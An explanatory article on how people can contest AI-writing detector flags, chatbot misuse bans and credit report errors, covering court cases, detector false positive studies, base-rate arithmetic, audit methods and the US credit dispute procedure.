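# How people can contest AI-use flags, misuse flags and account bans

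## What these labels are, and what contesting one involves

Many organisations now act on labels, which are classifications that software assigns to a person, an account or a piece of work, such as "AI-written" or "cyber abuse". Universities run essays through programs that estimate whether an AI system wrote them. Companies that offer chatbots scan conversations for signs of hacking or fraud, and lenders consult files that credit bureaus have compiled by computer. An AI-use flag marks a text, image or other work as wholly or partly made by AI. A misuse flag marks a person as using an AI service in a forbidden or dangerous way. Labels are sometimes wrong, and contesting one means arguing that the label, or a decision based on it, was mistaken and that the organisation responsible should reverse it.

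In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI because Turnitin, a service that checks students' work, had scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI. The university found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. He sued, and a Nassau County Supreme Court judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026).

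On 23 October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deactivated the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j, giving "cyber abuse" as the reason. Two days earlier, the researcher had published a description of reverse-engineering a Samsung television at home, which means taking it apart to work out how its software functions. The researcher also lost about $500 of credit, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Eleven days after the ban, the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access.

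Credit files caused similar trouble long before chatbots existed. In a case that reached a jury more than a decade ago, a bank turned down a loan that a woman had co-signed because Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, had mixed her file with someone else's. The file contained the wrong social security number and overdue debts that weren't hers. According to Inside Privacy's *FCRA Jury Award Highlights Compliance Risk*, she contacted Equifax eight times in two years without getting it fixed, and the jury found that the bureau had broken the law on correcting errors both negligently and wilfully. More recently, in a complaint posted by the law firm Consumer Attorneys, a plaintiff alleges that Experian, another of the three, kept a stranger's accounts in her file through disputes that ran from 2023 to 2025.

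### From score to label to decision

Most of these labels rely on a classifier, a program that uses measured features of a case to score how likely it is to belong in some category. The features might be patterns in a text, the words of a conversation or the entries in a credit file. The organisation uses them as a substitute for facts it cannot observe, such as whether a student cheated, a customer is breaking into other people's systems or a borrower will repay.

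To turn a score into a label, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the label applies. If a company sets it at 0.9, an account that scores 0.91 gets the label and one that scores 0.89 does not, though the two may have done almost the same thing. Raising the threshold spares more innocent people but lets more guilty ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software reduces both kinds of mistake, but the company still has to decide how to balance them.

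*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a post by Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, who called the blocks on people reverse-engineering devices "mostly accidental" and attributed them to "difficult decision boundaries". Someone repairing a television and someone attacking a stranger's network may ask a chatbot for much the same help, so their scores fall close together and it is hard to set a threshold that separates them. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a cybersecurity recruiter using the name tanwe suspected that the classifier had reacted to phrases like "penetration testing" and "exploit development" in résumés pasted into ChatGPT for screening. OpenAI did not confirm this on the forum, where its reply moved the matter to a private support ticket.

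Scores also differ in what they measure. Turnitin's percentage is the share of a text that its software classes as AI-written. Newby's 100% meant that the software classed all of his text that way, though it is easy to misread as certainty that he cheated.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates three things that calling such a decision "correct" can mean. The first is that the decision matches the truth, y, which is 1 if the student cheated and 0 if not. Nobody can see y, so the second is that the decision is the best one available from the features x. If p(x) is the true probability of cheating among cases with those features, and t is the threshold, the evidence warrants an accusation whenever p(x) > t. Organisations don't know p(x) either, so the third is that the decision follows the rule they actually use,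 which is to accuse whenever q(z) > t. Here q is a model's estimate of p, and z is the set of features on file, which may contain errors.

A wrong label can come in at any of these points. For the borrower, the error was in z, and even a flawless model could have refused her. For the television researcher, it was presumably in the model's estimate, or in a threshold set too low for that kind of work; the email of apology did not mention reverse engineering. The student's position is the most awkward. Suppose a detector is right that nearly all essays with certain features come from AI. A student who wrote one of the few exceptions is innocent, yet the evidence warranted the accusation at that threshold. Only further evidence about the particular case would help that student, not a better model, and this is the best argument for letting people contest even accurate software. The number of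 students in that position depends on error rates and how common cheating is.

The labeller is the organisation whose software assigns a label, and the decider is the organisation that acts on it. An AI company that bans an account is both. When a university punishes a student because of a Turnitin score, Turnitin is the labeller and the university is the decider. The roles are also separate in publishing when editors use detection tools to screen out machine-written submissions. Credit involves at least three parties, because a creditor supplies the entry, a bureau compiles the file and a bank refuses the loan. CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, a page by the American consumer finance regulator, therefore advises contacting both the bureau and the company that supplied the information.

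When these roles are split, it is possible that nobody decides. Newby's professor wrote to him that he had expected the university's integrity office to consider the file and reach its own view, but the office wrote in its notice that the professor had found Newby responsible. Each apparently thought the other was making the decision, and both relied on a detector's score. When Newby appealed, the office replied that a group of faculty had reviewed the professor's evidence and found it good enough. This confusion can't arise when an AI company bans its own customers, but that process has a different weakness, because the company that built the classifier also judges complaints about it.

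### Contesting, recourse and explanation

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision comes out differently, without disputing the earlier one. A rejected applicant who pays off old loans and applies again is using recourse. So is a security professional who joins the scheme described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), through which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, gives qualifying people access to models with fewer blocks. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision fitted the facts and tries to change the facts, while a person contesting the decision believes it never did.

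Recourse is easy to confuse with contesting a decision, because an organisation can offer recourse to a person who has a grievance. The woman with the mixed file could, in principle, have paid the stranger's debts and got her loan. A writer can rework honest sentences until a detector stops flagging them. Either might be the quickest way out, but the false label remains and the innocent person bears the burden. Verification has a milder version of the same problem, because it may prevent the next block but doesn't show whether the last one was justified.

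An explanation is less useful than it sounds. Much research on explainable AI has produced tools that show which features raised or lowered a score, or what small change would have flipped the result. Such a tool might show a rejected loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That is absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong somewhere. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it shows an error only among applicants with features close to hers. Her own rejection may still be right, and the bank can say so. Some people do not get even this much explanation. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that writers who say editors falsely accused them of using AI are left wondering what set the detector off.

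On the same analysis, three kinds of evidence do give grounds for reversal. A person can show that the data on file are wrong, as the borrower could. They can also present facts that the software did not use and that outweigh the score; a student could offer a saved history of drafts. Or they can show that other, equally well-supported models reach the opposite result. Newby's parents tried something like this when they ran his essay through two more detectors and got 0% from each. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of those detectors, since a weak one that disagrees with a strong one proves little. The judge did not have to rank them, because it was enough that the university had failed to consider the results at all.

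With all three kinds of evidence, a person argues that the organisation has misapplied its own principles. For example, a student can argue that the university wants to punish cheats and that they did not cheat. A person can also challenge the principles themselves, by arguing that AI use deserves no penalty or that the threshold allows too many false accusations. Freiesleben and colleagues set such arguments aside. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and in a negotiation it helps to ask the other side only for consistency.

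### Due process, and whom it binds

Due process is the legal term for the fair treatment an authority owes a person when it takes something away from them. Its four core elements are notice, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker and a remedy. Notice means telling people that they have been labelled, why, what effect the label has and how to answer it. Similarly, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for those who govern by AI to provide accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

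A procedure can have most of these elements and still fail, because they depend on one another. Newby received notice and answered in writing, but the officer who had issued the finding also ruled on the appeal, which in the judge's view made the right to appeal meaningless. Credit disputes can also fail at the review stage. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a paper by the American consumer law group NCLC, describes credit bureaus that forward a complaint to the creditor and accept whatever answer it gives.

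In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process restrains government, so a private company or college usually has no constitutional duty to provide any of this. At the University of Minnesota, a public institution, a student accused of cheating with AI could argue that his expulsion violated due process, but Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a federal court rejected the claim. At Adelphi, a private university, the judge asked only whether the university had acted arbitrarily and whether it had followed its own rules. The Adelphi student won because the university's code promised an adviser, a meaningful hearing and an appeal, and he had not really received them. The facts of the two cases differ, so the comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that a specific written promise may help an accused person more than a broad constitutional right.

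Other rules fill some of the gap. Statutes govern credit reports, and European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. California requires private schools to follow "fair procedure", according to *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, a note on the Newby case by the law firm LCW. Someone banned from a chatbot often has little to rely on except the company's own terms. Abiri thinks this is unsatisfactory because AI companies and platforms now hold power that people experience as public. He also doubts that appeals alone can fix the problem, because a good procedure can make the use of a rule fairer but cannot justify a private firm making the rule.

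### The steps in order

A contest procedure has five steps. Two of them belong to the design of the system, before any particular person complains.

1. Measure errors. The labeller and the decider find out how often the label lands on innocent people, and what share of all flags are wrong as a result. Without this nobody can say how much weight a flag should carry.

2. Give notice. The labelled person learns of the label, the reasons for it and the way to answer, and also whether the penalty applies in the meantime. The television researcher spent eleven days without an account.

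3. Assign the burden of proof, the rule saying which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. It should be fixed before cases arrive, or it tends to fall on the accused by default. Newby's professor noticed this at Adelphi, where the system, he wrote, "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

4. Review. Someone who did not make the original decision weighs the evidence from both sides and has the power to reverse it. The cybersecurity recruiter's appeal ended in a stock message saying that OpenAI would consider no further requests, which left the recruiter convinced that no human had read it.

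5. Provide a remedy. A reversal has to undo the consequences as well as the label, which may mean restoring an account and its balance, or a grade. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown got this far without a court, according to Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, by successfully appealing an F for suspected AI use. If a label has passed to other organisations, the correction has to follow it there. Each reversal is also a known mistake, and the labeller can use it to measure errors better next time.

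## Working out how many labels are wrong

The false positive rate of labeling software is the share of cases it wrongly flags out of all those the label doesn't fit. The false negative rate is the share it misses out of all those the label does fit. A correct label doesn't always mean wrongdoing, since an essay can be AI-written in a course that allows AI. Someone facing an accusation wants to know what share of flags are wrong, which is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of all flags. That share depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all checked cases that the label fits.

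Suppose an organisation checks N cases. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate. Then bN cases are guilty, and the software catches (1 − m)bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing wrong flags by all flags cancels N and leaves:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 10% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 900 essays correctly and 90 wrongly, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 180 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about 35% of its flags are wrong. The detector is equally accurate on each kind of essay in both cases, but the share of wrong flags rises because there are fewer AI-written essays to catch.

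This is why a low false positive rate can mislead. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turnitin puts its own rate below 1% for whole documents. A professor could easily read that as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent, when the chance is 9% and 35% in the two examples above. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector that is right about 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. Its flags are right 95% of the time if half of all essays come from AI, but only 16% of the time if 1% do.

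The share of wrong flags is even higher when the offence is rare. Suppose an AI company screens a million accounts, of which 0.1% are abusive, with a classifier that catches 95% of abusers and flags 0.5% of innocent users. It catches 950 of the 1,000 abusers and flags 4,995 innocent users, so 84% of the flags are wrong. To reduce that share to 10%, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one flag for every 9,500 innocent accounts.

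An organisation rarely knows its base rate, but it does know F, the share of all cases it flags. If the false positive rate is f, wrong flags can't exceed f times the number of cases, so the share of flags that are wrong can't exceed f/F. If a university flags 3% of essays with a detector whose false positive rate is 1%, up to a third of those flags may be wrong. If it flags 30%, at most about one flag in thirty is wrong.

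### Repeated checks on the same person

An honest student's risk of a false flag grows with the number of essays they submit. If they submit 40 essays and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. A university that acted only on a second flag would still accuse about 6% of such students.

Both figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag on a student doesn't make another more likely. Often they aren't, because a detector reacts to style and people write in a similar style each time. At the extreme, the 1% could be the same students every time, so one honest student in a hundred would collect 40 false flags and the other 99 would collect none. The average would still be 0.4 false flags per student, but a second flag on the same student would no longer add any evidence.

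False flags on real essays are close to independent, at least over a handful of texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays. Three of the six intake years, 2020 to 2022, came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In 2022, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays as AI or mixed. If errors were independent, that rate would leave 13% of applicants with at least one flag across five essays. The actual figure was 11.9%, and the 2020 and 2021 figures were below the prediction by a similar margin. So the errors clustered a little within applicants, though five essays can't show how much they would cluster over a whole degree.

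Errors are also correlated between detectors. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 AI models, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. In total, 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one detector, compared with about 21% if the errors had been independent. Running several detectors therefore multiplies false accusations. Agreement between two detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to wrongly flag the same texts.

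### Tests on text that must be human

To measure a false positive rate, a researcher needs texts that were certainly written by humans, and the easiest source is anything written before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In the best-known early test, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

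Schnell explains that several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the words in a text. AI writing tends to score low, but so does the writing of people who keep to familiar words and constructions in a second language. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average false-flag rate fell to 11.6%, so real AI help made the essays look more human. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, but false flags rose sharply after ChatGPT simplified the wording.

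That result no longer holds for the leading commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) drew 200 human texts at random from a public benchmark. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from a single multidisciplinary journal. All of these studies except Nakajima and Mizuno's also tested GPTZero, another commercial detector.

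| Test | Human texts | False flags, Pangram | False flags, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, six genres | 0–0.75%, by genre | 0–2.4%, by genre |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | none | none |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | none | none |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | none | none |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 (0.02%) | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1%, by year | 0.1–0.3%, by year |

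Some of these figures make the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector in each genre using the same texts they then tested it on, which a university marking unseen essays can't do. Most of the texts are also polished work by published writers. The results for the admissions essays, the closest texts in the table to student writing, are encouraging, but they count only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. If mixed and less confident verdicts count too, its false positive rate rises to between 1% and 1.6% per essay.

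Some products do worse. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 passages, and 16 of the 19 were fiction. An older open-source detector in Jabarian and Imas's test flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, sensibly concludes that no universal accuracy figure exists. Error rates depend on the tool, the threshold and the kind of writing.

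The same detectors flag a much larger share of recent texts. Karr and colleagues also ran 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%. These rates include both right and wrong flags, so they aren't false positive rates, and nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. The old abstracts suggest that most of these flags were right. No flags in 306 texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%, and dividing that by 14.9% shows that at most 7% of Pangram's flags were wrong. This holds only if human authors still write as they did in 2013, and some may have picked up phrasing from chatbots.

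The same calculation works for the admissions essays. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of them by 2025. Even if it wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays, its highest rate before ChatGPT, only about 1% of those flags would be wrong. The pre-ChatGPT essays include those from 2022, when the deadline fell a day after ChatGPT's release, and 2022 has the highest rate in most of the comparisons. If a few of those applicants used AI, the true false positive rate is even lower.

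### Who gets the wrong flags

A detector's average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher rate among international applicants and among people who had taken English tests, and found no evidence of one. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. A gap in flag rates alone doesn't prove that a detector is biased. If the false positive rates are equal and international applicants use AI more, a flag on one of their essays is more likely to be right than a flag on a domestic applicant's essay.

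The same caution applies to comparisons between academic fields. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts, and Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of the old abstracts in any field. With 70 to 84 old abstracts per field, a false positive rate of about 4% could have gone unnoticed, but not one of 26%. Either theologians use AI more than chemists, or the prose they write themselves has changed. The long academic words associated with high scores can't be the whole explanation, because theologians presumably used them in 2013 too.

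*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that, in Czech, essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English pattern. A detector that relied on predictability would therefore probably put native Czech writers at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for measuring bias, adds age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic to the traits worth checking.

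Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, separated style from authorship more directly than any comparison of groups can. They collected 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Each document came in two versions, before and after a professional editor polished it, so only the English changed. They ran both versions through 13 publicly available, non-commercial detectors. On the documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

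Editing pushed the detectors in different directions. Fast-DetectGPT went from flagging about 25% of the documents to a little over 30%, while MAGE fell from roughly 20% to under 10%. A student who paid for a good editor would therefore be more likely to be flagged by Fast-DetectGPT and less likely to be flagged by MAGE. The extreme false positive rates deserve less weight. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, so a rate of 100% may only mean that 0.5 is the wrong threshold for that detector. The shifts between versions are stronger evidence that these tools respond to style, but they are weak evidence about Pangram or GPTZero, which the study did not test.

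### Missed cases and changing models

Detectors with few false positives often miss a lot of AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite journal abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. It missed the most from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23, although rewrites by some other recent models were easy to catch. Epoch AI found that when a model imitated a particular author's style, detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its passages.

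Misses matter to innocent people too, because they reduce the number of correct flags but not the number of wrong ones. In the earlier example, where 2% of essays are AI-written, if students switch to a model whose essays the detector catches only 20% of the time, it makes 40 correct flags and the same 98 wrong ones. The share of flags that are wrong rises from 35% to 71%, even though the false positive rate hasn't changed.

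Published accuracy figures become outdated quickly. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, shortly after they finished. They recommend rechecking a detector whenever a new AI model comes out, and including older models in the check. Pudasaini and colleagues built their own classifiers, which did well on texts like those they were trained on but much worse on other kinds of text and on text from other AI models, apparently because they had learned the quirks of a dataset rather than general signs of machine writing.

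Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an error. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. They see this as a risk to honest writers who use AI only for polish. But their prompt asked for a rewrite rather than a grammar check, so the flags were wrong only if the university takes the label to mean "the student didn't do the work" rather than "AI changed this wording". People who want to hide their AI use can avoid flags more easily. After a commercial "humanizer" reworked the AI texts, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

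### The limit on any detector

Even a perfect piece of engineering would make some mistakes. Schnell sets out the standard argument by treating human and AI writing as two lotteries, each of which gives every possible text x a probability, P_H(x) or P_A(x). Suppose the two sources are equally common and the detector knows both lotteries exactly. Its best rule is to pick whichever source gives the text the higher probability, and it errs when the text came from the other one. Adding this up over all texts gives the lowest average error that any detector can reach:

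½ × [1 − TV(P_H, P_A)]

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two probability distributions of text are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time, and at 0.99 it is wrong 0.5% of the time. A longer text may carry more evidence, which increases the distance.

A university's problem is harder because each student's writing has its own probability distribution, which the university doesn't know. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a minimum false positive rate for this case. Suppose a student's writing is within a distance δ of the AI's. A detector's flag rates for two sources can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the student's false positive rate is at least the detector's catch rate minus δ. If a fraction π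 of students are that close, the university's average false positive rate is at least π × (catch rate − δ). With π at 10%, δ at 0.05 and a catch rate of 80%, that minimum is 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 students.

The theorem is sound, but the numbers in the example look too pessimistic for current detectors. Garland calls them illustrative and defends them as plausible partly by citing the 2023 TOEFL results, in which seven old detectors couldn't tell the essays from AI text. But he grants that a classifier may fail simply because it is a poor one. If, as in newer measurements, a detector catches 90% of AI essays with a false positive rate of 0.3%, the same formula implies that no more than about 0.4% of the writers can lie within 0.05 of the AI.

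His result for individuals is harder to avoid. If a university promises that no student will face a false positive rate above 1%, and even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A detector can therefore have a very low average false positive rate and still wrongly flag a few people again and again. Only evidence from outside the text, such as drafts or an oral examination, can protect them.

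### How an organisation can measure its own errors

Published tests use other people's texts, so an organisation that acts on labels needs its own figures. One way to get them is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged cases. If n independent cases turn up no errors, the true share of wrong flags could still be as high as about 3/n, which approximates the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true share were any higher than that p, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%. So if an audit of 300 flags finds no errors, the true share could still be up to about 1%. If it finds 30 errors, the true share is probably between 7% and 14%.

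The same rule applies to the zeros in the table. No errors in 200 texts is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%, and none in 495 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Epoch AI's limit is somewhat higher than the rule gives, because it took five passages from each author and, as it notes, passages by the same author are not fully independent.

An audit's accuracy depends on how well investigators can establish what happened in each case. Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* quotes the objection that a false positive in real use looks just like a genuine case. Rereading the essay won't settle the question. In the study by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each. Given a random pair of essays, one labelled AI and one labelled human by GPTZero, their ratings would have picked out the AI-labelled one about 70% of the time. Auditors therefore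 need drafts, interviews or account logs. They should also see flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without knowing which is which, or they may just agree with the software.

Auditing flags measures what share of them are wrong, but not what share of honest cases get flagged (the false positive rate) or how many cases the system misses. To measure those, an organisation can test the system on cases it already knows the answer to. A university can use essays written before ChatGPT or under supervision, plus AI-generated essays on the same assignments. An AI company can have staff do honest work that resembles abuse, such as taking apart their own devices, and see whether the classifier flags their accounts.

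Lower error rates take larger samples to confirm. Confirming a false positive rate no higher than 0.01%, the rate needed in the million-account example, takes about 30,000 innocent cases with no false flags. Testing on known cases is also the only practical way to count misses when the offence is rare. In that example, 50 abusers remain among some 994,000 unflagged accounts, and a random audit of 300 of them would have a 1.5% chance of finding even one abuser.

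Garland proposes a version of this for universities. Before using a detector, the university would collect confirmed human writing, sort it by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment, and record the false positive rate for each group, along with the share of AI essays the detector catches on the same task. He suggests using the detector only for the groups and tasks where it performs well enough, with a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds for different tasks seem reasonable, but if native and non-native speakers had different thresholds, two students with identical scores could get different verdicts, which is also a fairness problem.

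Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first cap the false positive rate it will tolerate, say at 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares detectors by how much AI text they still catch. Jabarian and Imas also want routine audits with published results, modeled on bank stress tests.

### Why overturn rates mislead

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the original decision, is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong, because few people appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Many organisations already have this figure, and anyone can calculate it from the counts of appeals and reversals that some AI companies publish.

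In the class where 2% of essays are AI-written, 98 of the 278 flags are wrong, or 35%. Suppose 20 of the innocent students and five of the guilty ones appeal, and the panel clears 15 of the innocent and nobody else. The overturn rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Now suppose there is no fee and a failed appeal carries no penalty, so 90 guilty students appeal along with ten innocent ones, and the panel clears eight of the innocent. The overturn rate is now 8%, although the share of flags that are wrong is still 35%.

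The overturn rate also depends on the reviewers. If they reject every appeal without reading it, the rate is zero, and a company could present that as proof of accuracy. The rate leaves out people who didn't appeal because they never saw the notice, can't write confidently in the language of the form or opened another account instead.

Successful appeals show the minimum number of wrong flags. If the reviewers were right to clear 15 students, at least 15 of the 278 flags, or 5%, were wrong. To estimate the total, the organisation can apply the same review to a random sample of the people who did not appeal.

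## How credit report disputes work, and where they fail

The United States has had a legal procedure for contesting database entries since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It is far more detailed than any procedure available to a student accused of using AI or a banned chatbot user. Tens of millions of Americans dispute entries each year, so there is plenty of evidence of where the procedure fails.

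Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, has tried nearly every part of the dispute process. According to ProPublica (2026), the three national credit bureaus listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers, and her credit score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the entry twice with the bureaus, then complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. She then sent another dispute by certified mail, and in January 2026 she sued all three bureaus.

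### One dispute, step by step

People can't contest an entry until they know it exists, and the Act requires two kinds of notice. One comes from furnishers, the lenders and other companies that supply data to the bureaus. Under the U.S. Code, a bank that reports a missed payment or a default must tell the customer in writing within 30 days. The other is the adverse action notice, which Maneesha Mithal, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described in Senate testimony in 2013. A company that refuses someone credit or a job because of a credit report must tell them so. It must also name the bureau that supplied the report and explain that they can get a free copy from that bureau and dispute any errors.

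The dispute itself follows a timetable, set mostly by the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*.

| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the dispute to the furnisher | Bureau | 5 business days after receiving it |
| Investigate and answer the bureau | Furnisher | Before the bureau's own deadline |
| Finish the investigation | Bureau | 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends new information |
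| Tell the consumer the result | Bureau | 5 business days after finishing |
| Describe how it investigated, if asked | Bureau | 15 days after the request |
| Report that a deleted entry has returned | Bureau | 5 business days after putting it back |

The bureau can't charge for any of this, and it must consider all the relevant information the consumer sends. It can end its investigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for example because the consumer gave too little detail to investigate. It must then tell the consumer why and what information is missing.

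Bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through a shared web system called e-OSCAR. According to NCLC, a bureau does little more than upload the dispute and send the furnisher a two- or three-digit code. The code can represent a claim such as "this account isn't mine", but not the evidence in a particular letter or court judgment. The bureau must also forward all relevant information, so the furnisher should be able to read the documents too. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) cites earlier NCLC research that found some furnishers neglected the documents and relied on their own data.

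The Act has always required a bureau to correct or delete an entry that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. If the lender has lost its records or never replies, the bureau must delete the entry, even if the debt was real. The consumer doesn't have to prove the entry false. Deletion doesn't cancel the debt, which the lender can still try to collect.

A bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell the consumer in writing and give the furnisher's name and address. Bureaus must also have procedures to keep deleted entries from reappearing, since a lender that never fixed its own records may well send the same error again.

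A consumer who wins a dispute can ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the faulty report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment purposes. The consumer has to request this and name each recipient.

A consumer who loses a dispute has no right of appeal, although Consumer Reports has called for one. They can add a short statement to their file, and the bureau may limit it to 100 words if it helps them write it. Later reports that include the disputed entry must mark it as disputed and include the statement or a summary of it. This probably helps little when a lender's software uses only the credit score.

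The remaining option is to sue. Consumers can sue a bureau for failing to investigate properly, but their rights against furnishers are narrower. Consumer Attorneys' *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)* explains that only the government can enforce a furnisher's basic duty to supply accurate data. A consumer can sue only over how the furnisher handled a dispute, and only if that dispute came through a bureau. Someone who disputes an error only with their bank therefore can't sue the bank under these provisions.

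### How often the files are wrong

The best evidence on errors comes from a study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. The researchers recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores, according to the FTC, matched those of the general public. A trained associate helped each participant check their reports, 2,968 in all, for errors that could affect their credit. Participants who found one filed an ordinary dispute. The researchers then pulled the reports again and, if anything had changed, got a new score from FICO, the main credit scoring company.

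Mithal reports that 262 of the 1,001 participants filed a dispute and 206 (21% of all participants) got some change to their credit reports. The changes altered 129 people's credit scores. For 5% of participants, the score moved into a lower risk tier, so the error had probably been making their credit more expensive. Only about one person in 250 saw a score change by more than 100 points.

The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This could overstate the number of errors, because bureaus must also delete true entries that they can't verify, or understate it, because some of the 56 people who got no change may have been right. Participants also had an expert's help, so the 79% success rate among those who disputed is probably higher than people achieve on their own.

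Defenders of the industry can cite a much smaller figure from the same data. Slides on the Utah Legislature's website report that 2.2% of credit reports had an error that could raise the cost of credit, and describe the other 97.8% as materially accurate. Both figures are right, because the larger one counts people and the smaller one counts reports. Each person has about three reports, and the 2.2% amounts to about 65 of 2,968 reports, spread over about 50 people. Most of the serious errors were therefore in only one bureau's file. A lender that checked all three bureaus might notice the discrepancy, but one that checked only the bureau with the error would not.

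Consumer Reports, a non-profit that campaigns for consumers and tests products, has published higher figures. In 2021 it asked volunteers to check their own files, and Ejaz (2021) told a House committee that 34% had found at least one error. But most of these errors were in personal details, such as a wrong address, and only 11% of volunteers had found a mistake about an account. When Consumer Reports repeated the exercise in 2024, 44% found an error and 27% found one about a debt.

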